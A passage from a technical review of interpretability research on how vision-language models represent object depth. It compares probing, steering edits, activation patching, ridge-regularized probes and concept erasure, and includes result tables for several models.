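| Depth direction, at the answer token | 51.0% | 47.6% | 89.8% |
| Prompt that warns against the two cues | 45.6% | 36.0% | 91.0% |
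| Estimated depth map as extra input | 48.6% | 51.8% | 88.8% |

When height was misleading, the edit closed about half of the gap between the model's answers and the readout. Random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the depth direction pushed the answers the other way, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the gain. A fixed tendency toward one answer doesn't explain it either, because the sign of the edit depends on the picture. That tendency accounted for the apparent success of the vertical edit in Liao and colleagues' study. The location of the edit also matters, since adding the same direction at the last token of the prompt did little.

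The main weakness is the size of the edit. An α of 1 adds a vector as long as an average hidden state, which may push the tokens far outside the range that real pictures produce. *Pretty Linear Liars* cites a warning by Makelov and colleagues that unnatural values can activate pathways that a network doesn't normally use. The random-direction control can't exclude this, since such a pathway might respond only to v.

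### Weaker results in other models and on photographs

The same procedure gave very different results in other models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Rendered, closer object smaller | Rendered, closer object higher | Photographs, closer object smaller | Photographs, closer object higher | Photographs, both cues right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +40.6 | +28.6 | +1.4 | +5.6 | −1.3 |
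| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | +41.6 | +39.6 | +12.0 | +15.3 | −1.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | +5.8 | +8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +8.6 | +3.6 | −7.7 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +20.8 | +10.2 | −6.7 | −5.6 | −8.9 |

On photographs, the edit gave Qwen3-VL-8B a net 3 more correct answers out of 209 and 8 more out of 144, but 4 fewer out of 305 when both cues were right. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0.3 to 6.7 points for the first gain, 1.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with a net change of three answers. Results on other benchmarks were no better. On the depth questions of CV-Bench, which asks about photographs, the edit lowered the model's accuracy from 95.7% to 93.5%.

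Strengthening a signal that a probe can read doesn't always improve the model's answers. In Gemma-4-12B, the readout was right on 83% of the photographs where a cue misleads, but strengthening the signal made the answers worse. A wrong sign can't be the main reason, because on photographs where both cues were right, most of the new errors came from pairs whose depth order the readout had correct. In Qwen3-VL-8B, however, most of the new errors came from pairs that the readout had wrong.

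Zou and Marttinen describe the null results as failures of the intervention, not as evidence that the depth signal is absent. That seems right, and the models might use depth along some other direction. But the results are still evidence against the claim that Gemma-4 reads depth order from v.

### Swapping depths in CueClash

Dan sizes his edits by the depths in the scene. For a statement such as "the red cube is closer than the blue cone", he swaps the two objects' depths along the encoding direction, in the image tokens that cover them. He also repeats the edit at four times the size. If the objects are 10 and 12 units away, a plain swap should make the hidden states represent 12 and 10. The larger edit should give 18 and 4, which reverses the order and makes the difference seven times as large.

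At layer 12, the fourfold swap changed Qwen3-VL-4B's answers to 21 of 240 statements (8.8%) in the intended direction, compared with 7 (2.9%) for a random edit. For the 8B model, the counts were 16 (6.7%) and 5 (2.1%). The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero.

The depth swap also shifted the model's confidence in the expected direction, which is stronger evidence than the flips alone. At layers 8 and 12, the log-odds of "True" rose by 1.2 to 1.7 on statements that the swap should make true and fell by 2.0 to 2.4 on those it should make false. An edit that only damaged the hidden states would not normally produce both shifts. Random edits tended to pull the log-odds toward zero, so Dan also compared them with the depth swap separately for statements that the model had initially answered "True" and "False". The depth swap still had the larger effect in both groups.

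By layer 20, edits to the image tokens had almost no effect, although depth remains easy to decode there. The answer apparently no longer depends on those tokens. Edits to the objects' names in the statement also failed. They lowered the log-odds of "True" even when the swap should have raised them, although a probe can decode depth from the names.

These edits can't show that the model uses depth rather than position in the picture. In CueClash the two are strongly correlated, and an object's position and size together explain 90% of the variance in its depth. Dan's depth direction contains only what position and size don't predict, so swapping it alone creates a combination that no real scene has. When he swapped picture position along with depth, the answers moved about as far at layer 8 as they did when he swapped depth alone, but much less at layer 12.

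Height and depth vary independently in Zou and Marttinen's scenes, so these scenes separate the two better. Zou and Marttinen also found far larger effects than Dan did, but the results aren't directly comparable because they tuned the edit's strength to correct as many answers as possible and tested questions on which the unedited model was often close to guessing.

### Moving objects left and right

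For horizontal position, there is good evidence that the answers depend on the tokens that name the objects. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, began with an experiment that needs no probe. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, copied some of the hidden states from the mirrored run into the original run, and measured

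shift = (P(original) − P(edited)) / (P(original) − P(mirrored))

where P is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. The shift is 0 if the copied states make no difference and 1 if the model answers as though it had seen the mirror image. Copying the image tokens mattered in early layers, and copying the text tokens mattered in later ones. Copying only the words for the objects mattered in a narrow band of middle layers.

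As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the picture's colors instead of mirroring it. The resulting shifts ranged from about −20 to 20. This control is not very informative, because recoloring hardly changes the answer to a left-or-right question, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

The researchers placed rendered objects at each position on a 4 by 4 grid to find directions for location. For each object and position, they took the hidden state of the object's name and subtracted that object's average over all positions. They averaged these differences over many objects to get one vector per position, which they call a spatial ID. They then added the vector for one side of the picture to the hidden state of an object's name and subtracted the vector for the other side.

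Across 11 models, these edits reversed a median of 64.6% of answers about real photographs, against 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The high figure for random vectors suggests that edits of this size do a lot of general damage. But if the edits only destroyed the information and left the model guessing, they would reverse about half of the answers, which is less than 64.6%. The size of the edits is unclear because the paper describes scaling each vector to five times the length of the word's hidden state, but also says that the edit roughly preserves that length. Adding a vector that long would normally make the hidden state much longer.

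When Kang and colleagues edited LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal representations to move objects up or down, the model's answers about front and behind also changed. The paper contradicts itself on whether "above" goes with "front" or "behind", but either way, height and depth were not fully separate in the model. An edit meant to change depth could therefore work by changing height.

Kang and colleagues' edits at the objects' names succeeded, while Dan's failed. The studies used different quantities, models and edit sizes, so their results don't directly conflict. A model could attach horizontal position to an object's name and still compare depths mainly through the image tokens.

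### Probes that predict well and steer nothing

An edit may also fail to change the model's answer because of a flaw in the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* compares editing directions from unpenalized and ridge probes. Neither network it tests is a vision-language model. One is a small network that predicts sequences of symbols generated by a simple random process, and the other is Llama-2-7B, which the researchers probed for people's years of birth.

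For each person, they gave Llama-2 the name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit would be the decade. To test a direction v, they copied one person's value along v into another person's hidden state:

Δh = (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) v

If the model uses v for birth year, the intervention should move the decade it predicts toward the source person's birth decade. The intervention error measures how far the model's output is from this expected result. For comparison, the researchers also trained a direction to minimize that error directly.

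| Network | Direction | Probe error, all data | Probe error, held out | Intervention error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 0.38 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 0.28 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on interventions | 0.689 | | 6.4 |
| Small network | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.0004 | 0.214 |
| Small network | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0049 | 0.0020 |
| Small network | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | | 0.0019 |

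In both networks, the unpenalized probe fits the training data best but is the least effective for steering. In Llama-2, its intervention error is the same as with no edit, and its high held-out error is a sign of overfitting. In the small network, steering with it does almost nothing even though its held-out error is less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, so the problem can't be detected from held-out error.

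The cause is the way regression assigns weights. Along each principal component of the hidden states (one of a set of uncorrelated directions), the ridge weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001. In the small network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight.

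The probe's large weights also explain why the edits are so weak. The shortest edit that changes a probe's output by D has length D/‖w‖, where w is the probe's weight vector, so huge weights make the edit tiny. In Llama-2, hidden states vary about 13 times as much along the ridge direction as along the unpenalized one, and swapping two people's values along the unpenalized direction barely changes anything.

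As λ increased, probe error on the fitted data rose steadily, while intervention error fell and then rose again, so a stronger penalty isn't always better. An infinitely strong penalty gives a direction proportional to the covariances, which for a label with two values is the difference between the two groups' averages. When Zou and Marttinen tried such a direction, it corrected fewer answers than their lightly penalized probe.

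The ridge results have limits. The researchers selected λ by intervention error, fitted and tested the main probes on the same data, and used only one large model. Even the best ridge direction only halved the intervention error in Llama-2. But the negative result is a warning for depth probes. If an edit along a weakly penalized direction has no effect, the probe may have found a poor direction in a model that uses depth.

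### Erasing the quantity

A researcher can also remove a quantity instead of changing it, and see whether the model gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as a word's part of speech from BERT, an early language model. How well a probe could read a property was uncorrelated with how much BERT's word predictions depended on it.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing all linear information about a quantity with the smallest possible change. When the true depth y of each example is known, the edited hidden state is

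h′ = h − β (y − ȳ)

where β is the encoding direction, the covariance of each column with depth divided by the variance of depth. This leaves what a regression of the hidden state on depth can't explain. In the two-number example at the start of this section, it removes depth from the first number and leaves the interference in both.

The method also works without the true depths. For a single quantity, the general formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reduces to

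h′ = h − β (ŷ − ȳ) / R²

where ŷ is the prediction of an unpenalized linear probe and R² is its score on the data used to fit it. An imperfect probe's predictions vary less than the true depths, and dividing by R² makes up for that. Afterwards no column has any covariance with depth, so no linear probe can have a positive R-squared on that data.

Erasure needs enough training examples to work on new pictures. With 384 pictures and 4,096 columns, the unpenalized probe reproduces the training depths exactly, so erasure looks perfect on the training pictures. On new pictures, ŷ is mostly noise, so the formula would leave most of the depth signal in place, and a model that used depth might be unaffected.

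The guarantee also covers only linear information in the data as a whole. A nonlinear probe may still recover depth, and so may a linear probe within one group of pictures. For example, if a column rises with depth for buses and falls with depth for sedans, its overall covariance with depth can be zero while a probe for buses alone works well. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes the overall guarantee from a stricter one that applies within each group.

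A more serious objection is that erasure also damages whatever is correlated with the target. In CueClash, depth explains about 88% of the variance in an object's row in the picture. After erasure, no linear combination of the hidden states covaries with depth, so none can explain more than the remaining 12% of the variance in row. If the model then failed at "which is closer?", the reason might be that it had lost the height cue it had been relying on.

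Methods that remove whatever a trained probe responds to have the same problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that the probe gave weight to unintended features even in a setup chosen to favor learning only the intended ones. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE described in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), removes one quantity while preserving the hidden states' covariance with a second. One could try using it to erase depth and keep height, but the result would be much easier to interpret if the two varied independently across the scenes.

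Erasure can also fail to detect that a model uses depth, because the model may compensate. If a researcher erases depth from two objects' image tokens, later layers might recover it from the surrounding floor, from shadows or from unedited tokens. The model might also fall back on the objects' height in the image, which usually gives the same answer. In Zou and Marttinen's collection of photographs, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of the pairs with a clear difference in height. Stable accuracy on ordinary photographs would therefore be weak evidence that the model never used depth, and pairs where height misleads would be a better test.

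A related experiment replaces information that the model generates. In *Ablate-to-Validate*, Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) trained LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B to produce a series of depth vectors before answering questions about relative depth. They then overwrote the vectors with zeros or random values, keeping their number and position the same. The models kept most of the accuracy they had gained from the training, and supplying correct depth vectors helped only slightly in some cases. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than the content of the vectors, such as the extra training. The models still received the image, so they may have used depth information from the image tokens instead.

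### What can move an answer and what normally does

A successful edit shows that later layers respond to a direction, but the unedited model may hardly depend on it. In Zou and Marttinen's results on rendered scenes, for example, the unedited model's preference between A and B varied only weakly with z. If z had normally decided the answer, the model would have been right about nearly all the scenes where height was misleading. The edit worked so well there because the model was giving too little weight to a signal it could respond to.

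On photographs, the unedited answers already tracked z. We would expect this if the model used z, but z and the answers might also both depend on something else in the picture. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes the same problem in brain research, where a hidden factor can influence both a signal and a response, so that the signal helps predict the response without causing it.

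A claim that a model normally uses depth would be much stronger if

- edits no larger than the differences between real pictures changed the answer;
- the answer changed by about the predicted amount, while answers about color or left and right stayed the same;
- random edits of equal length did less, including random edits along directions in which the hidden states vary a lot;
- removing depth, but not height or apparent size, lowered accuracy;
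- the unedited model tended to answer wrongly on the pictures whose depth the probe misread.

The depth edits in vision-language models meet only some of these conditions. Both studies compared their edits with random ones, and Dan included random edits along the 64 directions in which the hidden states vary most. But both used large edits and questions with only two possible answers. A model that estimates depth in centimeters, such as the flood-depth model, would allow a stricter test, since an edit for 20 cm should raise the estimate twice as much as an edit for 10 cm.

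Kang and colleagues provide some evidence of the last kind for left and right, including in the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. They projected the hidden states of the objects' names onto their horizontal and vertical directions. When the model answered wrongly, the projected positions tended to be wrong too. The result shows that text tokens in this model can hold spatial information related to its answers, but it doesn't extend to depth.

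### When the probe fails but the model uses the quantity

Zou and Marttinen probed the last token of the prompt. On rendered scenes, a probe for which of the two objects is closer was generally near chance, while a probe for the letter of the correct answer reached 91.3% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The difference probably comes from how they defined the two targets. They randomized which object was option A, so identifying the closer object requires both the correct letter and the order of the options. A linear probe can't combine the two, just as a weighted sum of two switch positions can't determine whether they match. The information needed to answer was present, but not in a form that the failed probe could decode.

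Other networks show a similar mismatch between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied vision models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, copying the hidden states of the objects' tokens from one picture to another strongly influenced the model's answer, although linear probes read the count from those tokens poorly. In the final layer, the probes did well, but copying the tokens' states had no effect on the answer.

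*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a looser example from Qwen3-VL-8B, on text-only puzzles. The direction with the strongest effect on the answers distinguished two kinds of puzzle only 54.0% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. This is weaker evidence about whether the model uses a signal than Huang and Chang's result, because a direction can affect the answer without identifying the type of puzzle. But it shows that ranking directions by how well they decode something can miss the influential ones.

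Copying hidden states between runs does not require a working probe, and it would suit the flood-depth model. A researcher could render the same street with 10 cm and 30 cm of water, run the model on both images with the same prompt, and copy the hidden state of one token from the deeper scene into the shallower run. If the estimate rose from 10 toward 30 cm, that hidden state would contain information about the water level that the model uses, even if every probe there had a negative R-squared.

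The result would still depend on the choice of token and layer. Copying the last token's hidden state at the final layer always transfers the next word of the answer, so a positive result there would not show where the model represents depth. If the state were copied at an earlier layer of Llama 3.2 Vision, the remaining cross-attention layers would still attend to the original picture and could move the estimate back toward 10 cm, so a partial shift could understate how much the model normally relies on the copied state.
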